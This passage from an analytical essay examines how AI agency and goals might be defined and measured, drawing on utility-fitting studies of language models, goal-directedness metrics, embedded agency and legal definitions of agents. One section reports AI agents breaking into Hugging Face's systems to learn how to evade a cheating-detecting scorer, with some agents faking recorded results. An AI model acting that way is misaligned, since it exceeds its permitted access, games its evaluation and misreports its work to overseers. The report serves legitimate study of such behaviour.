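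The comparison with algorithms suggests a further difficulty. If someone writes both the dividing and the subtracting version of Euclid's method for a simple Turing machine that represents numbers as rows of strokes, the most natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction, so the two versions can become the same machine. Studying that machine more closely would not show which algorithm it "really" runs, because the two differ only at a higher level of description. Some questions about an AI system's goals may be like this. Its internal workings might show that it responds to cheese and not to warmth, and still fit two descriptions of its goal.

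Observing a system in many environments and examining its internals narrows the possible goals a great deal, and few people would take the cheese-hating mouse seriously after seeing both kinds of evidence. This evidence still doesn't settle which of the remaining differences matter, or how to tell a goal from a mistake when a system does badly. Answering those questions requires an assumption about how well the system plans, or a purpose that determines which reward functions count as equivalent.

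### Choices by language models

Researchers have tried to find the goals of existing AI systems by asking them to choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to reply with only the letter A or B.

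The answers were not perfectly consistent, so the researchers fitted a statistical model to them. It assigns each outcome an average utility and an amount of random variation around that average. If one outcome's average is a point higher than another's, and the combined variation has a standard deviation of one point, the statistical model predicts that the language model will choose the higher-utility outcome about 84% of the time. The closer the predicted choices are to the real ones, the more the language model behaves as if it had a utility function.

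Larger models fitted better, and their preferences were less often circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for a model choosing at random. Larger models also gave a gamble roughly its expected utility, even when the question did not mention a gamble. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the American presidency in 2028 was close to the average for the individual candidates. This is fairly impressive, because the model had to treat two quite different descriptions of the same event consistently.

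Mazeika and colleagues also found that simple formulas could predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. For large models, these formulas predicted choices almost as well as the original fit. This shows that the model's internal activity contains information about utility, but not that the model uses it to choose, since a network can contain information that plays no part in a particular decision.

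Mazeika and colleagues conclude from these results that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". This leaves open whether these are goals, partly because a model's answers depend on how it is asked. Mazeika and colleagues recognised that framing and the order of the options can affect a model's choice, so they asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. This is sensible if the order adds only noise, but it can also hide how much the choice depends on the order. Suppose a model chooses x over y nine times in ten when x comes first and three times in ten when x comes second. Combining the answers gives x a 60% share, which looks like a mild preference for x, although the model usually chooses y when y comes first.

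Larger differences appear when the question changes more. From choices between numbers of lives in different countries, the researchers calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. When asked directly, the same model may deny that it values people from one country more than those from another. The utility function fits the choices under either of two interpretations. The pattern of choices may reveal the model's real values, and the denial may be only polite. Or the denial may reflect what the model was trained to care about, while a forced choice between two letters brings out associations that would have no effect elsewhere.

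Behaviour in more natural settings would help to decide. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which one painting someone should save from a museum fire. In a little over 60% of cases, the largest models named the option that the fitted function ranked highest in utility. With many options to choose from, that is far better than chance. In the other cases, the researchers would face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, because they would need to know whether the model had made a mistake or the fitted function misrepresented its preferences.

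At least one later study, *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), uses the method to study models' preferences about education without testing the method's main assumption. It treats the earlier paper as having shown that language models have coherent preferences. The models in the original tests are now old, and the exact figures may not apply to newer ones. Newer models may well be more consistent, since consistency tended to rise with model size. That would make their choices easier to summarise with a utility function, but it would not show that they act to bring about the outcomes they choose in the tests.

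### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators disagreed at first about the purpose of this behaviour. OpenAI initially reported that the agents had wanted to steal solutions to the test, according to the technology news site The Decoder. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had examined OpenAI's records with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

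In both accounts, the agents' broader aim is a passing score. The accounts differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face, and several kinds of evidence are relevant to this question.

Within hours of starting to communicate with one another, the agents had found a general way to work out the answer to any of their tasks, and one of them had checked that it was right. Theft would therefore have given them little they did not already have. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they got each answer and fail them for cheating. Many had been given tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way, so they wanted to know how to keep the scorer from detecting that they had cheated. OpenAI had not included such a check, and the agents could have just submitted their answers. Their behaviour makes sense only given this false belief.

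The agents also wrote down their reasoning as they worked. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026), the researcher from Redwood, reports that agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked. Some gave other reasons, such as finding solutions to particular tasks or gaining access to shared computers and passwords. About 700 agents took part, so "the goal of the attack" summarises many motives, and the original explanation was probably true of a few agents.

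Interest also faded when the search found nothing useful about the scorer. One agent that had organised much of the earlier work hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test itself, and it seemed to lose interest after others reported finding no connection. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, probably for an outside reason, so activity would have dropped anyway.

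The written reasoning should also be read with caution. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the recorded results of some of their actions, although the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. The agents showed little sign of disguising their reasoning, which makes it more credible. A more serious problem is that three people had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had carried out a small part of the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

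The best evidence is that the agents carried on even though they already had the answers, because this does not depend on trusting what they said. Like moving the cheese, it separates the two explanations, which predict the same behaviour while the agents lack both the answers and an understanding of the scorer, but different behaviour once they have the answers.

The investigators didn't need a definition of "goal" to draw this conclusion, but they did need to assume that the agents were reasonably sensible. An agent that planned badly enough might break into a company to steal what it already had. The assumption was easy to accept because these agents had just solved a series of difficult technical problems. So "goal" does seem to have a limited extensional target. When people compare two specific goals and roughly agree on how competent a system is, there can be a right answer that the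 evidence favours.

The evidence is less clear about the motive for the attack. Some agents took part in experiments that risked ruining their own chances of passing, to discover something useful to the others. This could mean that they cared about the group's results as well as their own. One researcher noted that some agents had been trained to collaborate, which might explain it. But recruiters looked for agents that had little time left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose because it had already seen a forbidden answer. An agent in that position would have had no reason to refuse, even if it cared only about its own score. To separate the two explanations, investigators would have to find agents that volunteered while still expecting to pass.

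## Whether agency is already close to mathematics

Closeness to mathematics looks like the easiest of the four conditions for agency to meet, because economists have had an exact theory of preferences and choices since the 1940s, and most formal work on agents builds on it. The people who investigated the Hugging Face attack, though, compared the agents' possible goals without using any mathematics.

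### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities, such as a 30% chance of cheese and a 70% chance of nothing. A certain outcome counts as a lottery too. The theorem assumes four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
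- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it likes some mixture of A and C exactly as much as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third thing. A mouse that prefers cheese to crumbs also prefers a coin toss between cheese and a nap to a coin toss between crumbs and a nap.

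If an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, one can assign a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. One can find these numbers by experiment, by offering the agent choices between outcomes and lotteries. For example, if getting nothing is assigned 0 and cheese is assigned 1, and the mouse is indifferent between certain crumbs and a 30% chance of cheese with nothing otherwise, then the crumbs must be worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

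The choice of 0 for getting nothing and 1 for getting cheese was arbitrary. Assigning them 32 and 212 instead would give crumbs a utility of 86, just as 30° Celsius converts to 86° Fahrenheit. On both scales, crumbs are three-tenths of the way from nothing to cheese. By the theorem, any two utility functions for the same preferences differ only in their zero point and the size of their unit.

"Prefers" therefore meets the second condition at least as well as "warmer" did. It puts outcomes in order, and a numerical scale follows from a few principles. It is less clear whether "agent" meets the condition, because the theorem assumes something that has preferences and gives no test for finding such things.

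### Every behaviour maximizes something

An obvious test for agency, whether something behaves as though it were maximizing expected utility, excludes nothing, as Rohin Shah and others have pointed out. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of a creature that twitches on the ground. The twitching maximizes expected utility if the creature's utility function returns its highest value, 1, for whatever the creature in fact does in each situation.

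The trick and the redescription that made the polite guest's choices consistent both work because the theorem sets no limit on how finely one may describe an outcome. If an outcome is the whole sequence of exchanges, even the woman who paid three pennies to end up where she began maximizes some utility function, since she may value a round trip for three pennies above everything else. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that any history of behaviour is coherent in this sense.

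Limiting what the utility function may depend on restores some content. Suppose a mouse runs back and forth between two rooms for ever, though it could stay in either, and its utility may depend only on which room it is in. If it preferred one room, it would stay there, so the only function that fits its behaviour values both rooms equally. That function fits every other behaviour too, so it explains nothing. But the limit isn't part of the theorem, so someone still has to judge that a mouse might sensibly care about rooms and not about round trips.

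AI Impacts argues that, despite the example of the twitching creature, coherence considerations push systems towards goal-directed behaviour. That may be true, but it is a claim about which systems are likely to exist, and it presupposes the idea of goal-directed behaviour.

### Agents inside the world they act on

Standard models also assume a clean boundary between the agent and its world. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to explain the problem. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can therefore treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and choose the presses that work best. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it.

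Emmy is playing real life. She is smaller than the world around her, so she cannot hold an accurate model of all of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so other things can change her and she can change herself. No screen or controller marks exactly where she stops and the world begins.

AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, is like Alexei, the video game player in Demski and Garrabrant's "Embedded Agency", because it is outside the environment it acts on. It assigns a probability to every environment that a computer could simulate, revises these probabilities as it observes more, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. Demski and Garrabrant call such models "dualistic".

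Even a trivial choice can go wrong for Emmy. Suppose she can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the $10, she cannot use the usual formula to work out what would happen if she took the $5, because the formula divides by the probability that she takes the $5, which is 0.

A program that reasons by proof can do worse. Suppose a program searches for a proof of the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 otherwise. If a proof exists, the program finds it and takes the $5, which makes the first half of the sentence true. The second half is also true, because the program does not take the $10, and logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. So if the sentence has a proof, it is true, and the program can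 prove this. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, anyone who can prove that a sentence is true if it has a proof can also prove the sentence. A proof therefore exists, and the program will find it and take the $5 if it searches for long enough.

Demski and Garrabrant consider some repairs. A program that looked for the shortest proof about either note would take the $10 here, but bad proofs can also be short, and in a more complicated world the program might find one of those first. Adding a little uncertainty about what the program will do often fails too. For example, a robot might believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so always turn left because it expects the damage to have other bad effects.

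Turing's model of a human computer also draws an idealized boundary, since nothing written on the paper can change the rules the clerk follows. That was harmless because logicians only wanted to know which functions the clerk could calculate. Alignment researchers want to know whether a system would change its own goals, copy itself or stop people from switching it off, and a model in which the agent is not part of the world leaves out all of these.

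### Predicting a mouse better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take on the question that von Neumann and Morgenstern left open, of how far a system is pursuing a goal at all. Like Orseau and colleagues, they start from Dennett's idea that we may ascribe a goal to a system if this helps to predict what it does. Their score for a system and a utility function U is

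max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(choice) − log(1/n) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions, and n is the number of options at each one. E is the average over what the system does. The policies π′ are predictions of how something pursuing U would behave, and the formula uses whichever predicts best.

MacDermott and colleagues get these predictions without assuming that agents are perfect. For each level of expected utility that a policy could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it, which they call the maximum-entropy policy. For a single decision, this policy chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(β × u), where u is the option's expected utility. When β is 0, the policy is completely random, and as β grows, it gets closer to always taking the best option.

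Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse that can tell which runs towards it 90% of the time. Let cheese be worth 1 and no cheese 0. The best predictor also goes for the cheese 90% of the time, which requires e^β = 9, or β ≈ 2.2. With logarithms to base 2, its average score is

0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ −0.47.

Guessing at random scores log₂ ½ = −1, so the mouse's goal-directedness is −0.47 − (−1) = 0.53 bits. Goal-directedness is 0 for a mouse that ignores the cheese and chooses at random, and 1 for a mouse that always finds it. If the cheese were worth 2 instead of 1, β would halve and goal-directedness would stay the same, as it should, because the unit of utility is arbitrary.

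The wind-up toy that always veers left gets the cheese half the time. No assumption about wanting cheese predicts its movements better than chance, so the toy scores 0, and the measure distinguishes it from the mouse. But if U instead gives 1 for ending up on the left, the toy scores one bit.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid the twitching creature's trick by allowing a system's own actions to be left out of the utility function. But with only two corridors, we can tell exactly what the toy did from where it ends up, so excluding actions is not enough and someone still has to choose sensible outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on this choice. They also note that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would not be very informative.

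A mouse that runs away from the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.53, because β can be negative. The score reflects how unlikely it is that the mouse succeeds or fails by accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of adding a minus sign for systems that do worse than chance.

Carnap would have asked whether the definition is fruitful, and it does have some theorems. One is that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. A system pursuing a result next week must therefore also be goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow, so an observer doesn't have to wait indefinitely for evidence.

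In small experiments on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, a simulated agent tried to reach a corner without being blown over a cliff. Its score fell towards 0 as the researchers made its moves more random. When they then widened the target from one square to as many as four, the score for reaching it fell even though the agent still behaved perfectly, because a larger target is easier to hit by accident.

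### No cheese, two cheeses, two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. They begin with cases where it seems to fail. If a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other, so the mouse might seem to be pursuing cheese whatever it does. The same is true of a stone, which cannot move, and of a mouse that will fall into a black hole whichever way it turns.

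MacDermott and colleagues already answer most of this in the original paper by proving that a system scores 0 for any utility function it cannot affect, which covers both the empty maze and the stone. Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the theorem may deal with the stone, but object in a footnote that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed. This is true, but it doesn't undermine the measure, because none of the behaviours is goal-directed at all.

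They are less sure that the theorem covers the black hole, because the mouse does have a choice of routes. The formula gives 0 here too, because if both routes are worth the same, the only maximum-entropy policy is the random one, which cannot do better than chance. A utility function that also depended on the route could give a different answer, but that would be a different goal.

A score of 0 does not prove that the mouse has no goal, since a hungry mouse may search every corner of an empty maze for food. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as evidence of goal-directedness and warn that a system may have goals even when this evidence is missing.

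The objection about granularity is more fundamental. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would still come if it could eat the cheese only later. The measure can sometimes help. Suppose there are four corridors, one with cheddar, one with brie and two empty, and the mouse always goes to the cheddar. If we assume that it wants any cheese, the best prediction gives cheddar and brie a probability of 1/2 each. A random choice would give each corridor 1/4, so the score is log₂ ½ − log₂ ¼ = 1 bit. If we assume that it wants cheddar, we can predict its choice with certainty, and the score is 2 bits. For a mouse that goes to each cheese half the time, "any cheese" still scores 1 bit, but "cheddar" scores only about 0.2.

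The measure can distinguish two goals only when an experimenter puts both in the maze. For example, it cannot distinguish the goal of reaching cheddar from the goal of reaching a particular brand of cheddar until the maze contains two brands, and one can always describe the goal more finely. The original paper says that the choice of variables matters but gives no rule for choosing them.

The simple measure assumes a single agent in surroundings that do not reason about it, so it does not cover two mice that can both smell the cheese and each want to reach it first. What is rational for each mouse depends on what the other will do. If one sees the other walk away from the cheese, for example, its best move depends on whether the other is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Game theory can handle such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations grow exponentially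 with the number of possible decisions. One could still get a score by treating the second mouse's present habits as part of the maze, but the score would apply only until those habits changed.

Rajcic and Søgaard are not satisfied with looking inside the system either. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than guessing. They infer that the same goal can take too many internal forms for such a program to recognize. This is weak evidence, since the program was given only the raw numbers and no record of the networks running, and they admit their choice of program may be to blame. Their other argument is more convincing. A mouse might search for cheese while representing only "something yellow", so part of what makes cheese its goal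 lies outside its head.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system alone. This seems right as a description of the measure, but it is a weaker objection than it sounds. Mutual information is also a relation between two chosen variables, and engineers who rely on it do not regard it as a matter of opinion. The goal-directedness score is just as definite once someone has fixed the decisions, the outcomes and the surroundings. However, engineers usually know which signals they want to protect, whereas someone examining an unfamiliar AI system may not know which outcomes to check. Rajcic and Søgaard do not object to using the measures as practical tools in suitable settings, but they would rather watch how groups of AI systems behave in realistic simulations.

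### Trying and being able

The 90% mouse might have a perfect nose and sometimes not bother to follow it. Or it might follow its nose every time, but have a nose that is wrong one time in ten. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, want to tell these apart. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a system uses its abilities for a given goal:

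(actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result).

A mouse with a perfect nose could get the cheese every time, so its score is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A mouse with the poor nose cannot get it more than 90% of the time, so its score is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ (0.9 − 0.5) = 1.

| Mouse | MacDermott and colleagues | Everitt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect nose, always follows it | 1 bit | 1 |
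| Perfect nose, follows it 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0.8 |
| Nose right 90% of the time, always follows it | 0.53 or 1 bit | 1 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 |

The poor-nosed mouse has two possible scores on the older measure because of the boundary problem. The mouse responds unreliably to where the cheese is if its nose counts as part of it, but perfectly to what it smells if the nose counts as part of its surroundings.

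Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models had to build towers from a set of three, four or five imaginary blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task they had to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement was off by a random amount, typically about 10%. The other tasks were to plan two towers of nearly equal height, to build such towers despite distractions and actions that sometimes went wrong, and to do all of this while also measuring the blocks.

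To find out what a model was capable of, the researchers also tested it on each part of the job separately. For instance, they asked it only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size but always chose the blocks it estimated to be tallest. If the model's real towers were shorter than the simulated ones, it had not made full use of its ability to measure.

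Most of the models fell short of full marks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, even though it wrote that it should probably take several measurements. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, and mostly also in a separate test of how often they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling one model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

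These results are reasonable evidence that the score tracks something stable and distinct from plain success. For example, GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers to order but no better than the other models when it also had to plan them. The method assumes that a short task requires less motivation than a long one, and that the models knew how to combine the parts. It also measures only how hard a model works for the goal in its instructions. A model trained to keep its answers short may have stopped measuring because it was pursuing brevity instead. All eight models are now old, and the researchers could not properly test the reasoning models of the time, which kept making up measurements.

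### Newer measures

Everitt and colleagues' definition works only for tasks that divide into parts. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) study both behaviour and internal representations in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, find its way to a target square on grids of different sizes, ranging from no walls to a full maze. It made more mistakes on larger and more crowded grids, as expected of a system with limited ability. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the target, made no significant difference.

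When the model needed a key to open a door on the way, it reached the target every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another layout with two equally short routes, it took the one with the useless key about two times in three. A measure based on the target alone would treat these detours as mistakes. One could also say that the model had a weak goal of collecting keys, and the experiment does not settle which description is better.

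Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that extract information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the target, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. So the model may sometimes have moved sensibly according to an inaccurate map, which helps to distinguish a mistaken belief from a lack of interest in the goal. Even so, Arghal and colleagues state that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

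Other recent proposals use different standards. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria, Chiappetta and Mahari drew on American case law and philosophy for a graded test of intentionality. Part of the test grades how stable a system's goal is. A system that only reacts is at level 0, one that can state its goal but is easily diverted is at level 1, and one that keeps its goal within one conversation or other short task is at level 2. Regulators might find such grades easier to use than a measure in bits, but nobody could prove much about them.

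*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) reports a view on which something is not an agent if a short formula describes its behaviour. Orseau and colleagues count AlphaGo as an agent because its behaviour has a short description in terms of a goal. The two views are compatible if "formula" means a description of the mechanism, but read literally, the first implies that a perfectly single-minded system would not be an agent because it is so easy to predict. Researchers can evidently write exact definitions of agency fairly easily, but they have more difficulty showing that any of them is the right one.

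### Squeezing arguments

In the 1960s the logician Georg Kreisel showed that one can sometimes prove that an informal concept has the same extension as an exact one, meaning that both apply to the same things. The proof uses two exact conditions, one clearly sufficient for the informal concept to apply and one clearly necessary. The extension of the informal concept must lie between the extensions of these two. If a theorem shows that whatever meets the necessary condition also meets the sufficient one, all three extensions are the same.

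Kreisel's example was logical validity. The informal idea of truth under every interpretation leaves it unclear what counts as an interpretation, for example whether one may talk about collections too large to be sets. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, gives a version of Kreisel's argument for first-order logic in three steps:

1. If one can derive the conclusion from the premises by the standard rules of proof, the argument is valid, because each rule leads only from truths to truths.
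2. If an argument is valid, it has no counterexample in the whole numbers. Consider "for every x there is a greater y, so there is a y greater than every x". Read as a claim about whole numbers, this has a true premise and a false conclusion, so it is invalid whatever else might count as an interpretation.
3. If an argument has no counterexample in the whole numbers, one can derive its conclusion by the standard rules. This follows from the usual proof of the completeness theorem, which Gödel first proved in 1929.

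Smith contrasts this with "tall". A man over seven foot is certainly tall, and a tall man is certainly over five foot, but no theorem shows that every man over five foot is over seven foot. Exact sufficient and necessary conditions for a concept are easy to find, but they don't settle exactly what it covers unless they pick out the same cases.

Smith thinks people first have to sharpen the informal concept of validity partway, as with computability. People can reasonably call "the cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" valid or invalid. It becomes clearly invalid once they decide that validity depends only on logical words such as "every" and "not". Only then can a squeeze fix the concept's extension. Smith believes a squeeze is possible for computability too. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (Dean and Kurokawa 2021) describes the requirement differently, saying that squeezing works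 where the principles people already accept about a concept implicitly contain an exact definition.

Consistent preference, a concept close to agency, nearly passes. Someone who maximizes expected utility surely has consistent preferences. If consistent preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, their theorem implies that anyone with consistent preferences behaves as if maximizing expected utility. The weak step is the claim that consistency requires all four axioms. Someone who cannot compare a career in music with one in medicine violates the completeness axiom, but few people would call her inconsistent.

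### An attempt to squeeze "agent"

These conditions are only an illustration, and someone else might choose better ones. A system is an agent if it has a model of its surroundings and an explicit goal, works out the likely results of its options, and chooses the one that best serves the goal. A chess program that searches ahead meets this sufficient condition. The necessary condition is that, in at least some surroundings, one can predict the system's choices better than chance from a goal that does more than describe the system's actions.

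Even the sufficient condition is open to dispute. An account based on self-maintenance might exclude the chess program, and *A Matter of Time* (2026) holds that even a living thing's tendency to maintain itself falls short of full agency. To get further, one has to set such accounts aside, as logicians set aside limits of time and paper, and define "agent" more precisely, in something like the sense programmers use.

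Many systems still meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one. One can predict when a thermostat will turn on the heating by assuming that it aims at 20°, but it has no model of the room and compares no options. The same seems true of a bacterium that swims towards sugar, and of the mouse if it follows the smell of cheese purely by habit. A system built on a language model might meet only the necessary condition or both, depending on what happens inside it.

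No theorem can close the gap between these two conditions, because a system can meet the necessary condition without meeting the sufficient one. Suppose a second program only looks up moves in a table that lists the chess program's move in every possible position. The two programs play identically, so they get the same score on any measure that depends only on behaviour. The lookup program meets the necessary condition, but it does no planning, so it fails the sufficient one.

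One could reply that the table would be far too large to build. Perhaps any reasonably small system that succeeds in a wide enough range of surroundings must contain a model of them, and a theorem proving this would narrow the gap. But someone would have to decide what counts as small enough and wide enough, just as someone has to decide what height makes a man tall. A limit on size also wouldn't rule out thermostats.

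The alternative is to change the sufficient and necessary conditions until they cover the same systems. Dropping the requirement for a model or planning from the sufficient condition would make thermostats agents. Adding that requirement to the necessary condition might exclude some systems that Dennett would call agents because of their behaviour. Either change would sharpen the concept further before the squeeze begins, and people who want the word for different purposes could reasonably sharpen it differently.

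## Whether those who need a definition need the same one

Even when people strongly need an exact definition of a term, they may not all need the same one. To decide who counts as a "resident", a tax office may count the nights someone spends in the country, while a public library may only ask for a local address. Both need a definition and would notice if theirs failed, but nobody expects one definition to serve both.

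The logicians of the 1930s needed a definition of computability for a single purpose, which came from the Entscheidungsproblem, so a definition that worked for one logician worked for all of them. Engineers, lawyers, AI developers and biologists all use the word "agent", but they would not all count the same definition as a success.

### Agents and other software

Engineers mainly want to distinguish agents from other programs, so they know which tests and safeguards to use. In 1995 the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings offered a weak and a strong notion of an agent. Wilson and colleagues summarise the weak notion as software that runs independently, communicates, responds to its surroundings and takes the initiative in pursuit of goals. The strong notion adds features people usually ascribe to humans, such as beliefs, intentions, obligations and emotions. Wilson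 and colleagues think that AI researchers kept only the weak notion, and that this was a loss.

Later writers disagreed even about the weaker features. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) compares two accounts. Floridi and Sanders (2004) required an agent to interact with its surroundings, run without outside control and learn from experience, but not to have goals. Barandiaran, who also defends the self-maintenance account, gave a definition with his colleagues in 2009 that required goals or norms but not learning. A program that learns from its users but has no goal could count as an agent under the first account but not the second. Wissuchek and Zschech combine the two lists of requirements and then grade systems on eight dimensions.

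The AI companies' own definitions also differ. *Defining AI Agents*, the September 2026 survey of criteria, quotes OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's is "systems where LLMs [large language models] dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A simple program that pays someone's bills on the first of every month seems to meet OpenAI's definition, but it does not meet Anthropic's because it uses no language model.

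The survey's main concern is that researchers cannot compare their results if they test very different systems under the same name. It therefore sorts the existing tests by five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. Grading avoids the need for a sharp boundary, but five grades do not put systems in a single order like the one "warmer" gives for bodies. If one system is more autonomous and another learns better, we cannot say which is more of an agent without deciding how much each dimension counts.

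The computer scientist Ian Foster has a more ambitious use for the concept. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster 2026) proposes that agency should join the file and the process (a running program) among the basic concepts of the field. Foster writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". An operating system can stop a process that uses too much memory without any information about what the process is for. But an agent that manages a company's servers might respond to a fault by renting more computers, and the company might not notice the cost until the money was gone. Foster wants engineers to give such a system a budget that reflects how much its goal is worth. For him, a good definition would make problems like this easier to state and solve, which is close to what Carnap meant by fruitfulness.

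Foster's working definition has four parts: a goal, a memory that lasts between interactions, a set of possible actions and observations, and a "policy generator", which works out what to do as the system runs. Software that restarts servers whenever too few are working is not an agent under this definition, because it follows a rule its programmers fixed in advance. Nor is a language model without a memory. A chess program works out its moves as it plays, but its programmers gave it a complete model of the game, so it seems to fail too. Chai and Railton, however, count AlphaZero as an agent. Foster does not present his definition as a formal model, and he deliberately leaves open what it takes to satisfy a goal.

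Engineers seem to be converging more on a typical example of an agent than on a definition. The example is a language model that has tools and a memory and works through many steps with little supervision. Most of the definitions require some independence and some kind of task or goal. They differ on whether an agent must learn, remember or contain a language model.

They also tend to assume that a person supplies the goal. OpenAI describes the goal as the user's task, and Foster's agents work towards goals that people have given them. Alignment researchers worry about systems that pursue some other goal. An engineer who equates a system's goal with its instructions cannot describe that case.

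### Thresholds and responsibility

Lawyers already use "agent" to mean someone who acts for another person, the principal. An employee who orders supplies for a firm, for example, can commit the firm to paying for them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents in this sense under common law. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that software is not a legal agent just because it looks and acts like one. It mentions a case in which Air Canada tried to avoid liability by suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal rejected. Courts need to hold a person or company responsible for the harm, and a definition that made the chatbot responsible would have left the customer with nobody to pay him.

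Lawyers also need the concept of intent. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) distinguishes three uses for it: helping to determine whether someone has agreed to a contract, how much blame someone deserves, and whether a risk was foreseeable enough to create a duty. These uses may require different things of an AI system. A shop that receives an order from a customer's AI system needs to know whether it can rely on the order, which does not depend on whether the system wanted the goods. Gervais and Nay conclude that the law can give weight to what AI systems do without treating them as persons or as conscious.

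If liability depends on intent and AI systems have none of the human kind, harm that would be unlawful if a person caused it might go unpunished. Ayres and Balkin discuss this problem in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, they think the law should ascribe intentions to AI programs, including the intention to cause the foreseeable results of what the programs do. A court could apply this rule without finding out what, if anything, a program was aiming at.

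Regulators need thresholds, so that they can supervise some systems more closely than others. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose the Functional Intentionality Test for this purpose. Evaluators give a system a score from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- Purpose: it keeps to a stable objective.
- Foresight: it anticipates the consequences of its actions.
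- Volition: it starts actions that nobody asked for.
- Temporal commitment: it keeps to its plans over time and after interruptions.
- Coherence: its steps fit together as means to its ends.

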